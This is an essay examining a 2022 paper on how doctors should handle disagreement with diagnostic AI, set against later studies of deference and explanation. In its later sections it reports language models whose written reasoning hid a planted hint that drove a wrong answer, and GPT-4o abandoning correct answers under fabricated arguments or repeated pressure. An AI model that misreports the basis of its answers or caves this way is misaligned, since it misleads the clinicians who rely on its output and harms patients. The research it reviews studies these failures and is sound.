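# Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel on meaningful disagreement between doctors and medical AI

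## The paper and the problem it addresses

A decision support system is software that helps a doctor diagnose or treat a patient. The newer ones are AI systems trained on many past cases, and some of them produce their own diagnosis, which the doctor can compare with hers. When the two diagnoses differ, the cause is often an error, such as the doctor misreading the file or the software misclassifying a scan, and finding the error resolves the disagreement. But diagnosis is uncertain, and sometimes the two differ although nobody can find an error in either.

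In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (2022), Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia K. Nagel ask what doctors ought to do when they disagree with a medical AI. They propose a set of terms and then argue for norms, in eight pages and without an experiment. All three belonged to the Applied Ethics Group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. *AI & Society* received the paper in May 2021, published it online on 16 March 2022 and printed it in 2023, in a special issue called "Embedding AI in Society".

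Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel give an example from breast cancer diagnosis. A doctor examines a patient's results and finds no cancer, but the AI system she uses for a second opinion reports early-stage cancer. Neither she nor anyone else can identify a mistake in her reading. The software is working properly, and she can see how it might have reached its result. She is also not certain enough of her own reading to dismiss the system's. The patient still needs a single diagnosis, and someone will have to take responsibility if it is wrong.

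Kempt and colleagues call any mismatch between a system's output and the doctor's own diagnosis or expectation a conflict. Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, who called conflict "the gadfly of thought", they hope that the right kind of conflict will make doctors look again and diagnose better. They think this depends on clear norms for handling conflict, and that clinics lack such norms.

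### Three types of system

The room for conflict depends on how much of the diagnostic work the software does. Kempt and colleagues sort systems by meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough influence over an automated system to be responsible for what it does. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons. They take its application to medicine, and the three types that go with it, from Yu and colleagues (2019) and Braun and colleagues (2020). The standard concerns whether the people who use or supervise a system can access and steer its decision process, however capable the software is. Its purpose is to fit the technology to the ethics of clinical decisions rather than the other way round.

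A conventional system takes over a limited task and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Examples are Ana, a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history, and software that helps to take and sort medical images. An integrative system gathers evidence, makes a first assessment or recommends a diagnosis, largely on its own, but a doctor still decides. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel also count radiomics as integrative. This technique uses software to extract numerical features that a human reader could not pick out from a scan. A fully autonomous system would gather the evidence, make the diagnosis and recommend the treatment, with hardly any opportunity for a person to step in.

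The paper concerns the integrative type. Conventional systems give a doctor little to disagree with. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel leave out fully autonomous systems because their arrival seemed too uncertain to support more than speculation, and because they offer few lessons about how a doctor should disagree.

The first of these reasons was already open to doubt in 2022. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease while no specialist checked its readings. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Screening for one disease falls well short of Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel's definition, which includes recommending treatment, but it is more than speculation. The second reason is stronger, since a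 doctor who never reviews a result has no chance to dispute it. Because the types depend on human control, the same software can be integrative in a clinic where doctors review its output and autonomous in one where they do not.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers studied faultless disagreement between people long before anyone applied the idea to machines. Their central notion is the epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally able to judge it. Peer disagreement is disagreement between two such people.

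David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), which Kempt and colleagues cite, contains the standard example. Friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill evenly, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. Both have done this many times and are right about equally often. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until the two answers seem about equally likely. This is the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own, so disagreement should lower one's confidence.

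A little arithmetic shows why the view is attractive. Suppose each friend gets the sum wrong one time in ten, independently of the other. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. There is at most a further 1% chance that both are wrong in different ways. Before comparing answers, each friend could reasonably be 90% confident. Learning that the answers differ is enough to lower each friend's chance of being right to just under one half.

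If the equal weight view were applied in the clinic, a doctor who considered the system her peer would have to become nearly undecided every time it contradicted her. Kempt and colleagues do not endorse that conclusion. They draw on the philosophical literature mainly for the more modest idea that people who disagree in earnest must accept that the other side may be reasonable and that their own knowledge has limits. But they think doctors may come to *feel* that a conflict with software is one between "equally weighty beliefs", whether or not it is, and their worries about daily practice start from that feeling.

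### Two expected harms

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel call the resulting pressure "shadow expertise". The system's diagnosis stands beside the doctor's like a second expert's, and she may feel that she has to defend her own judgement against it. The two are not on equal terms, because the doctor must take responsibility for her errors and software cannot. A system meant to help her therefore places on her a burden of justification, the duty to give reasons for her decision (the authors mostly write "burden of proof").

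One harm they expect, building on an argument by Grote and Berens (2020), is that doctors will grow reluctant to propose their own diagnoses. A doctor who suspects a rare disease takes a risk, since the common explanation is usually right. If a system has suggested a different diagnosis, and she cannot reason with it as she could with a colleague, being wrong has worse consequences for her. She may then stop suggesting rare diseases, and a tool meant to raise overall accuracy may lower it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel think matters would be worse under a design proposed by some computer scientists, in which the system offers a diagnosis only where its confidence for a given disease clearly exceeds the individual doctor's success rate. The system would then contradict a doctor only on diseases where her record is the weaker one.

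The other harm comes from avoiding conflict with the system. A doctor can wait for its diagnosis and agree with it without forming her own. Formally she still decides, but she only confirms or denies the system's diagnosis, and in practice the software has replaced her expertise. McDougall (2019) had raised a similar concern, from the patient's side, about machines that give their answer first.

There is little direct evidence on whether medical AI makes doctors reluctant to name rare diseases, and the closest results suggest the opposite. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a system that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology, the medicine of hormones. For diseases with an incidence below 1 in 100,000, junior specialists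 working alone named the right diagnosis first in 25.6% of cases. After five of them reviewed PULSE's output, each scored between 46.7% and 50%. PULSE also tended to err towards rarer and more elaborate explanations, so it hardly discouraged anyone from considering them. However, these were test cases in which nobody would have blamed a participant for a bold guess, whereas the harm that Kempt and colleagues describe comes from fear of blame.

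### Does it matter who goes first?

The second harm is easier to test because researchers can control whether the doctor or the system gives the first diagnosis. If Kempt and colleagues are right, doctors who see the system's output before forming a view should agree with it more often, including when it is wrong.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a small effect of this kind among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional reading. Final readings matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second, partly because most findings were absent from most images, which makes agreement easy. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged, which 71% of the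 first group's readings marked present, against 65% of the second's. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap was only two points (67% against 65%), so seeing the flags from the start made more difference for less urgent findings.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found that incorrect AI recommendations misled radiologists about as often whether they appeared before or after the radiologists' own reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale used to grade suspicion. Radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and revised a correct judgement towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it second. Heatmaps that marked the image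 regions behind the AI's output roughly halved both rates, a far larger effect than changing the order. The deliberately high error rate makes these percentages a poor guide to ordinary clinics, but it does not obviously favour either order.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite of what we would expect from the second harm. The five specialists who diagnosed first and consulted PULSE afterwards ended up very close to it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between their leading diagnoses and PULSE's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate cohort, three specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. Their correlations were lower and more varied, from 0.29 to 0.75, though their accuracy was similar. With groups this small, individual habits could account for much of the difference, but the result does show that doctors who form a view first may still give it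 up after consulting the AI.

In a larger trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, and other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% on average. The 43 who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

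This result is awkward for Kempt and colleagues, but it does not refute their argument. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so a doctor who simply copied its answers would have scored well too. The AI-first group's high marks are therefore compatible with the loss of independent judgement they fear. The trial also showed that letting the doctor go first can compromise the AI's second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's initial suggestions 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

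Agreement is a rough measure of deference, because doctors and software can make the same error separately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who could see the AI's suggestions with doctors who could not see them because the software ran in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. Deference therefore explains at most a modest share of the agreement in this study, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

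Doctors who see an AI's reading also do not always defer to it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human reader checked a first reading by either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI rather than a colleague.

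Doctors who have already made a judgment vary widely in how often they change it when the AI disagrees. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists changed only 5% of the provisional readings that conflicted with the AI's flags. Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also judged first, but they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 conflicts (79%), and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were correct. Switching often can be sensible when the software is that accurate, and refusing to switch is not good in itself.

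Patient trust, as well as accuracy, is a reason to have doctors judge first. In the second experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the story had made their own assessment before looking at the AI's output. Participants saw that order as protection against overreliance.

Kempt and colleagues also write of software replacing expertise, a slower loss that an hour-long experiment cannot detect. Sánchez reports one relevant study, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres began using it routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes between them could explain the drop. Sánchez treats such findings as grounds for further research.

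## Which conflicts count as meaningful disagreements

Kempt and colleagues sort conflicts by cause and illustrate them with three patients whom a doctor examines for breast cancer using a decision support system. In the first case, the doctor miscopies the patient's history of cancer treatment from the file and plans treatment as if there had been none, while the system's output correctly refers to the earlier treatment. This conflict comes from a mistake, meaning an error by the doctor. In the second case, the system reports very late-stage cancer in a patient who has no complaints, and it soon turns out that the software misread the images. This is a malfunction, meaning an error by the system. In the third case, described earlier, only the system finds early-stage cancer, and nobody can identify an error.

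When the doctor has made a mistake or the system has malfunctioned, the obvious remedy is to go with the side that made no error. Only the third case, in which neither has erred, calls for further norms. That case can exist only if "error" refers to how a diagnosis was reached, not to whether it is true. The third patient either has cancer or does not, so the doctor or the system must be wrong about her. If every wrong diagnosis counted as a mistake or a malfunction, the third case could never occur. Kempt and colleagues allow for this when they describe both diagnoses as lying within the range of probable results. Software that flags a harmless shadow because it closely resembles an early cancer has worked as it should, even though its output is false, whereas software that flags the same image because of a label printed on the film has malfunctioned.

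Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel's appeal to Dewey suggests that conflicts caused by errors can still be useful. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey held that reflection requires conflict, although conflict does not always lead to it. In the first patient's case, the conflict prompts the doctor to go back to the file.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a larger example from Germany. The software alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal but it had rated the image highly suspicious. Alerts appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the rest. Two radiologists read each mammogram in German screening, so the other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Still, the alerts made radiologists look again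 while leaving the decision to them.

### Can software disagree at all?

Kempt and colleagues take seriously the view that a diagnostic system cannot meaningfully disagree with a doctor. Such a system detects patterns without knowing what they represent, and its output may rest on an arbitrary misreading of some feature of an image. They compare it to a parrot that repeats a sentence without understanding it, which nobody would treat as disagreeing with them. Treating the system as an opponent would also be unfair to the doctor, who would have to justify her decision against an output that may reflect only the software's lack of common sense. They therefore class conflicts of this kind as malfunctions.

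Taken alone, the parrot comparison is too broad. It would also make the conflict over the third patient a malfunction, because the system is still detecting patterns when it reports early-stage cancer. Kempt and colleagues resist this conclusion because they think an integrative system is more than a tool. It may do most of the cognitive work of a diagnosis, assess features on its own and steer the procedure accordingly, and some systems use evidence that doctors cannot produce. They add that because such systems are hard to explain, it is understandable that doctors experience these conflicts as disagreements.

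That last point is in tension with the rest of their account. Opacity may help to explain why a conflict *feels* like a disagreement, but they go on to argue that a disagreement is meaningful only if the doctor can understand how the result came about. A more opaque system will therefore produce more perceived disagreements, fewer of which will be meaningful. The account avoids the problem of the parrot by changing the test, so that the doctor must be able to understand the output but the software need not.

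Kempt and colleagues take their three types of system from Braun and colleagues. They report Braun and colleagues' objection that "conflicting diagnoses" is a misnomer, because most clinical situations have no single correct way forward and a diagnosis is only a judgement of relative certainty, given the available evidence, resources and theories. Kempt and colleagues reply that doctors have at least pragmatic reasons to treat a complex system's diagnosis as something they can disagree with. People's perceptions of machines also shape the norms they expect to apply when working with them, so a clinic has to take perceived disagreements into account.

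This reply shows why clinics need norms for perceived disagreements, but not that any of these disagreements are real. A better answer starts from the decision the doctor has to make. Suppose she puts the chance of cancer at 2% and the system puts it at 40%. Both estimates may be reasonable because the diagnosis is uncertain, but they still conflict, because the first is a reason against a biopsy and the second is a reason for one.

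The positions in the two papers are also closer than this exchange suggests. Braun and colleagues actually called "deviance" a misnomer, meaning the idea that a doctor who decides against the system departs from a course already known to be right. Kempt and colleagues would also reject that idea.

### The conditions

Kempt and colleagues derive their conditions from disagreement between people, including the philosophical work on epistemic peers. They do not set them out as a list, but they amount to four:

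1. Neither the doctor nor the system has made an error.
2. Both positions are reasonable.
3. The doctor recognises the limits of her own knowledge.
4. The doctor can understand how the system reached its result, at least well enough to read an assessment of the evidence into it.

When two people disagree, both must meet the third condition. Software cannot acknowledge its limits in the same sense as a person, so when a doctor disagrees with a medical AI, only the doctor must meet this condition.

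The fourth condition separates meaningful disagreements from merely perceived ones. In a meaningful disagreement, the doctor can see what supports the system's diagnosis, whereas in a perceived one her only reason to doubt it is that she reached a different diagnosis. A disagreement can also be meaningful when the system rejects a diagnosis because the evidence falls short of a procedural standard, since the doctor can examine both the evidence and the standard.

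This condition is meant to ensure that the disagreement can be debated. If someone insists that a claim is true but refuses to explain why, others have nothing to examine and could only change their minds without a reason. Kempt and colleagues think that questions of taste cannot be debated either, because the reasons are purely personal. But a debatable disagreement need not be solvable. Two radiologists can discuss a faint shadow, understand each other perfectly and still differ, because the image does not settle the matter. Requiring meaningful disagreements to be solvable would exclude the cases for which Kempt and colleagues want norms.

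Kempt and colleagues think that doctors cannot exchange reasons with current AI systems as they do with each other, so "debatable" must mean that the doctor can weigh the grounds for the result herself or discuss them with other people. Language models have since put in question the claim that doctors cannot exchange reasons with software.

### Evidence the doctor cannot assess

The fourth condition is hard to meet in radiomics, because the doctor cannot see the features the software extracts and so cannot check whether they support the diagnosis. Braun and colleagues also saw the danger that people will then only compare success rates, and measure the doctor's expertise against the machine's, when the machine should add to the doctor's expertise.

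Kempt and colleagues consider this worry rather theoretical. Radiomics often supplies evidence before the doctor has formed an opinion, so there is nothing for it to conflict with. If she does have an opinion, she asked for the analysis herself and should have expected a variety of results, including some she thought unlikely. In their view, even a surprising result can count as a meaningful disagreement, because she used the system intentionally.

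This makes the condition too easy to meet. A doctor can deliberately consult any opaque system, including one whose output rests on an arbitrary misreading of the image. If intention were enough, requiring her to understand how the result came about would add nothing. Her decision to use radiomics shows that she thought the method relevant to this patient, and it gives her a reason to take the result seriously, but it does not help her see why the system produced that result. In some hospitals the decision may not even be hers, because the software runs on every scan.

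Knowing the method's track record could partly fill the gap. Doctors rely on many laboratory tests whose chemistry they can't explain, because they know roughly how often the tests are wrong. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 2%, and a radiomics method flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless growths. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag 18 of the 20 with cancer and 98 of the 980 with harmless growths. A flag should therefore raise her estimate to 18 in 116, or about 16%. She can debate this figure, for instance by asking if the developers tested the method on patients like hers. But that debate concerns the method's reliability rather than what this scan shows, so it satisfies the fourth condition only in a weaker form.

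### Recognising a malfunction

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel stipulate that nobody made an error in the example of the third patient. A doctor in a real conflict has no such assurance, and often cannot tell whether she is facing a malfunction or a disagreement.

Sometimes only a later review can show whether a conflict was a meaningful disagreement. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, AI outputs differed from radiologists' reports on 546 of 650 chest scans (84%), and 340 of these conflicts concerned nodules that called for action. A specialist who later reviewed the conflicts agreed with the original report in all but two. This suggests that very few were meaningful disagreements, although a reviewer with the same training as the original readers may make the same mistakes.

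Radiologists also miss errors while looking at the image that would reveal them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested gradings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers simulated the AI and planted the errors, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary practice, but they show that experience offers limited protection.

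Doctors who read an image correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside AI estimates that were sometimes wrong. When the trainees classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. Their own reading was evidence that the system had malfunctioned, but they acted as though its estimate might be right.

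The advice to side with whoever made no error has a further problem, because software can be right for the wrong reasons. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes ten cancers that screening had missed even though the AI had given the mammogram an intermediate or elevated risk score. In seven of the ten, the AI had marked a different region of the breast from the one containing the cancer. A doctor who checked the marked region and found nothing would have had good reason to dismiss the output as a malfunction. She would have been right that the software had made an error, but the patient did have cancer. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* contains similar cases. In five breasts that the AI scored highly enough for recall, it failed to locate four of the eight cancers correctly.

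The condition that neither side has made an error is therefore easier to apply if it means that reasonable checking has not revealed one. Doctors will then count some disagreements caused by hidden malfunctions as meaningful, at least for a while. That is a drawback, but a norm for doctors can only depend on what they can find out.

### Explanations that are plausible but not faithful

Much of the diagnostic software of 2022 gave doctors little more than a score or a marked region. Language models can give reasons in fluent medical prose, but a plausible explanation is not always faithful. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Language models may therefore satisfy the fourth condition less easily than they seem to. Researchers have tested faithfulness mostly on the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer.

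One method is to remove the evidence that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and reran the question, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six smaller or older models, in which removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Correct answers changed less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%).

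These figures probably overstate the problem. When several findings point to the same diagnosis, removing one should not change it. A good doctor would still diagnose pneumonia if someone deleted the cough from the notes, even though the cough was one of her reasons. This may also partly explain why correct answers did worse, since they tend to come from easier questions with more clues.

In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen medical arguments for a wrong answer, but not the hint that caused it.

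Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' reasoning text as well as their answers. They altered clinical details in exam questions, for example changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Two clinicians checked a sample and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of cases, but faithful reasoning should at least have reflected the change. In 72.9% of cases across eleven openly available models, most of them small, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the change. When the researchers changed a question about acute mountain sickness to the chronic form, one model still wrote about the acute form. Corrupting the reasoning text made almost no difference to accuracy.

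Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" because it does not determine the answer. They add that it need not misdescribe what did determine the answer, and that it may still help a reader check it. For example, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify it from textbook knowledge. The justification would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues warn that such justifications invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors. They also found that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers using chains of thought relied on them as an account of how the model works.

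The example shows that the fourth condition is ambiguous. Kempt and colleagues require that the doctor can understand how the diagnosis "came about", which calls for a faithful explanation. They also write that she must be able to read an assessment of the evidence into it, which needs only a plausible explanation. The weaker requirement is sufficient to make a diagnosis debatable. If the system's output points to a cluster of calcium deposits, the doctor can look at the deposits and judge whether they suggest cancer, regardless of how the software reached its diagnosis.

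But the weaker version makes malfunctions harder to recognise. If a stray hint or a flaw in the image produced the output, a fluent medical justification will make it look like a reasonable diagnosis, and the doctor will mistake the malfunction for a meaningful disagreement. Careful reading will not always expose the malfunction. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, and that only an intervention, such as changing the input, can reveal this. A doctor with a patient waiting will rarely have time for such tests.

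Better-designed software could do some of this work for her. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares explanations from two language models with those from a simpler predictor, which adds up weighted contributions from identifiable concepts. The task was to predict the course of clinical trials from their written protocols, not to diagnose patients. After the researchers removed the evidence cited by one of the language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gave exactly the same probability for 37% of protocols. The simpler predictor's explanations were more faithful, and every passage it cited was in the protocol. Of the language models' supporting quotations, 16% to 19% could not be found there. A reader can at least check for this problem without access to the model.

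## Whether an AI can be a doctor's peer

On Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel's account, a disagreement can be meaningful even if the doctor understands how the AI reached its diagnosis but the AI doesn't understand how the doctor did. A disagreement between peers also requires each to be able to answer the other. In a companion paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue that doctors cannot have such a disagreement with an AI.

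The companion paper asks whether software could replace the doctor who gives a second opinion. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A doctor who gives a second opinion has the same standing as the first doctor and takes the same care. A conflict between them is therefore a peer disagreement, and under the equal weight view it should lower the first doctor's confidence.
2. Doctors resolve such conflicts by exchanging reasons, meaning the evidence and medical theories that led each of them to a diagnosis.
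3. A diagnostic AI gives no reasons, only outputs that a doctor can interpret.
4. A diagnostic AI does not respond to the doctor's reasons.
5. A doctor and an AI therefore cannot resolve a conflict as peers do, and the AI cannot simply take the second doctor's place.

Kempt and Nagel also say that only fully licensed doctors count as peers in diagnosis. This requirement would exclude software by definition, so the premises about reasons matter more.

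### Interpreting an output

Kempt and Nagel accept that some AI systems are not complete black boxes. They discuss LIME, a technique that estimates which features of a case most influenced a model's output, and concede that these features come "relatively close" to reasons. But a radiologist who suspects cancer can explain why the ragged edge of a lump matters and how much weight she gave it. A doctor using LIME learns only that the edge influenced the output, and has to supply its medical meaning from her own assumptions. Kempt and Nagel conclude that an interpretable output is useful as additional evidence but cannot be an independent check on a doctor's diagnosis.

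This conclusion is too strong. The doctor interprets the ragged edge, but she does not choose which feature LIME highlights. If LIME highlights a feature she overlooked, it has checked her reading in at least one respect.

An output of this kind still meets the weaker standard that Kempt and colleagues set in the later paper, because the doctor can read an assessment of the evidence into it. The two papers are compatible, since a conflict with an AI can give a doctor something to weigh even if the AI isn't a peer she can discuss it with. However, they suggest different responses, since a meaningful disagreement gives the doctor reason to re-examine the case and the lack of a peer gives her reason to consult a colleague.

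### Do doctors exchange reasons?

Lang questions the premise about doctors in a commentary for the same journal, asking in its title whether they are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic" when they request a second opinion. If they often just read a colleague's conclusion and adjust their own, a human second opinion works much like an AI's output, and the AI's lack of reasons counts less against it.

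Professional guidance gives this doubt some support. The CMPA, which provides legal advice and protection to Canadian doctors, tells them to strongly consider a consultant's advice. If the advice does not seem appropriate, a follow-up discussion "may be warranted". Disagreement can therefore be a reason for a discussion, but the guidance does not require one.

Kempt and Nagel could answer that reasons need only be available on request. A doctor who usually accepts a colleague's reading without discussion can still ask about one that surprises her and expect an answer. This is a good reply, but it makes the premise a standard for doctors rather than a description of them. That weakens their case against Braun and colleagues, who see a second opinion as further evidence for the doctor to weigh. Kempt and Nagel reject this view partly because, in practice, doctors treat second opinions as assessments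 by equals.

The clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* variously compared asking an AI for a second opinion to asking a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert colleague.

### Software that responds to arguments

Kempt and Nagel wrote that a doctor can give a machine as many reasons as she likes without changing how it interprets the data. She might be able to change its settings, but they thought she would keep adjusting them until the output looked sensible to her, which would defeat the purpose of using the machine as a check.

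Language models do respond to arguments. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested three models on 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. In one experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered a question and then received a message saying that it was wrong and that a clinician preferred another answer. Some messages included an argument for that answer. The argument came from the question set's explanation if the clinician's answer was correct. Otherwise, the researchers used an argument that GPT-4o had written earlier, when told to justify that answer.

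GPT-4o corrected 19.6% of its initial errors when given no argument and 93.5% when given a valid one. But fabricated arguments raised the share of trials in which it abandoned a correct answer from 1.2% to 31.2%. Mentioning the clinician's authority without an argument had much less effect, raising the correction rate to 28.3% and the rate of abandoning correct answers to 3.8%. Combining authority with an argument raised the correction rate to 97.8% and the rate of abandoning correct answers to 38.7%.

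GPT-4o also changed its answers when given no new reason to. When it was told ten times in a row, without explanation, that someone disagreed, it abandoned a correct answer at least once in 22.7% of 216 cases, though usually not for long. When told that three doctors unanimously preferred a particular wrong answer, it switched in 22% of trials. This is easier to defend, because the agreement of three doctors is some evidence. The rate fell to 0.7% when GPT-4o was also told that a clinical guideline supported its original answer, although it never saw the guideline.

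The premise that software does not respond to reasons is therefore false of at least some current systems. A revised premise would be that software does not separate good reasons from bad ones reliably enough. The experiment supports this only in part, because GPT-4o accepted valid arguments three times as often as fabricated ones. Zhu, Pan and colleagues also did not test doctors on the same arguments, and doctors can be misled too, as when the radiologists accepted planted errors in mammogram gradings. Still, Kempt and Nagel's worry about settings also applies to conversation, because a doctor who keeps arguing until the AI agrees with her may have checked very little.

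An AI may be able to give reasons without being able to respond to them. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its diagnosis, so a doctor who debates that explanation may be debating an argument that played no part in the diagnosis.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel would let clinics keep using AI for second opinions under a rule of disagreement. A doctor can go ahead if an autonomous diagnostic AI confirms her diagnosis, but must consult another doctor if the AI contradicts it. The rule is meant to save work when the doctor and the AI agree, and to have two doctors exchange reasons when they do not. Its wording leaves open how large a conflict must be to require a second doctor. The rule refers to a diagnosis that "contradicts" the doctor's, but the paper's introduction refers to one that deviates "too far". If a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 2%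 and the system puts it at 5%, a clinic would need a threshold to know whether to call a colleague.

The rule also depends on the doctor judging first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short post about the paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first could work backwards to a matching one. They suggest software that only reacts to her diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 was far more likely to list the doctor's suggestions when it had seen them first. The software should therefore give its diagnosis only after she has recorded hers, and without seeing it.

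Kempt and Nagel defend the rule by imagining a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague reaches a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two doctors can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we would not allow the doctor to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The story gives the doctor good reason to ask someone else, but not to disregard the colleague's conclusion. An excellent diagnostician's opinion is still evidence after their death. The doctor could re-examine the patient with it in mind, come to share it and take responsibility for it herself. The weight she should give it depends on how reliable the colleague was.

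### What accuracy adds

Kempt and Nagel regard a track record as a "global argument" that does not apply to a particular disagreement, but an invented example suggests that it does. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, correctly 80% of the time, and an AI does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. Both are right for 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of patients. The table extends the calculation to 1,000 patients and adds a version with the same accuracies but more errors that coincide.

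| Result among 1,000 patients | Independent errors | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 750 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 150 |
| Only the doctor right | 80 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 |
| AI right when they disagree | 180 of 260 (69%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Both right when they agree | 720 of 740 (97%) | 750 of 800 (94%) |

A doctor who knows only that the AI disagrees with her should think there is a 31% chance that she is right, assuming that their errors are independent. That chance would be 50% if she and the AI were equally accurate. The AI is not her peer because it is more accurate, and the reasoning behind the equal weight view implies that she should give its answer more weight than her own.

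These percentages are averages, and she may have information about this patient that the AI lacks, such as the result of an earlier biopsy. Discussing reasons with a colleague is a good way to find out whether she does. Kempt and Nagel say that without such reasons a disagreement is decided in favour of one side but not resolved. The distinction is fair, but a doctor who has to decide still needs to know which side is more likely to be right.

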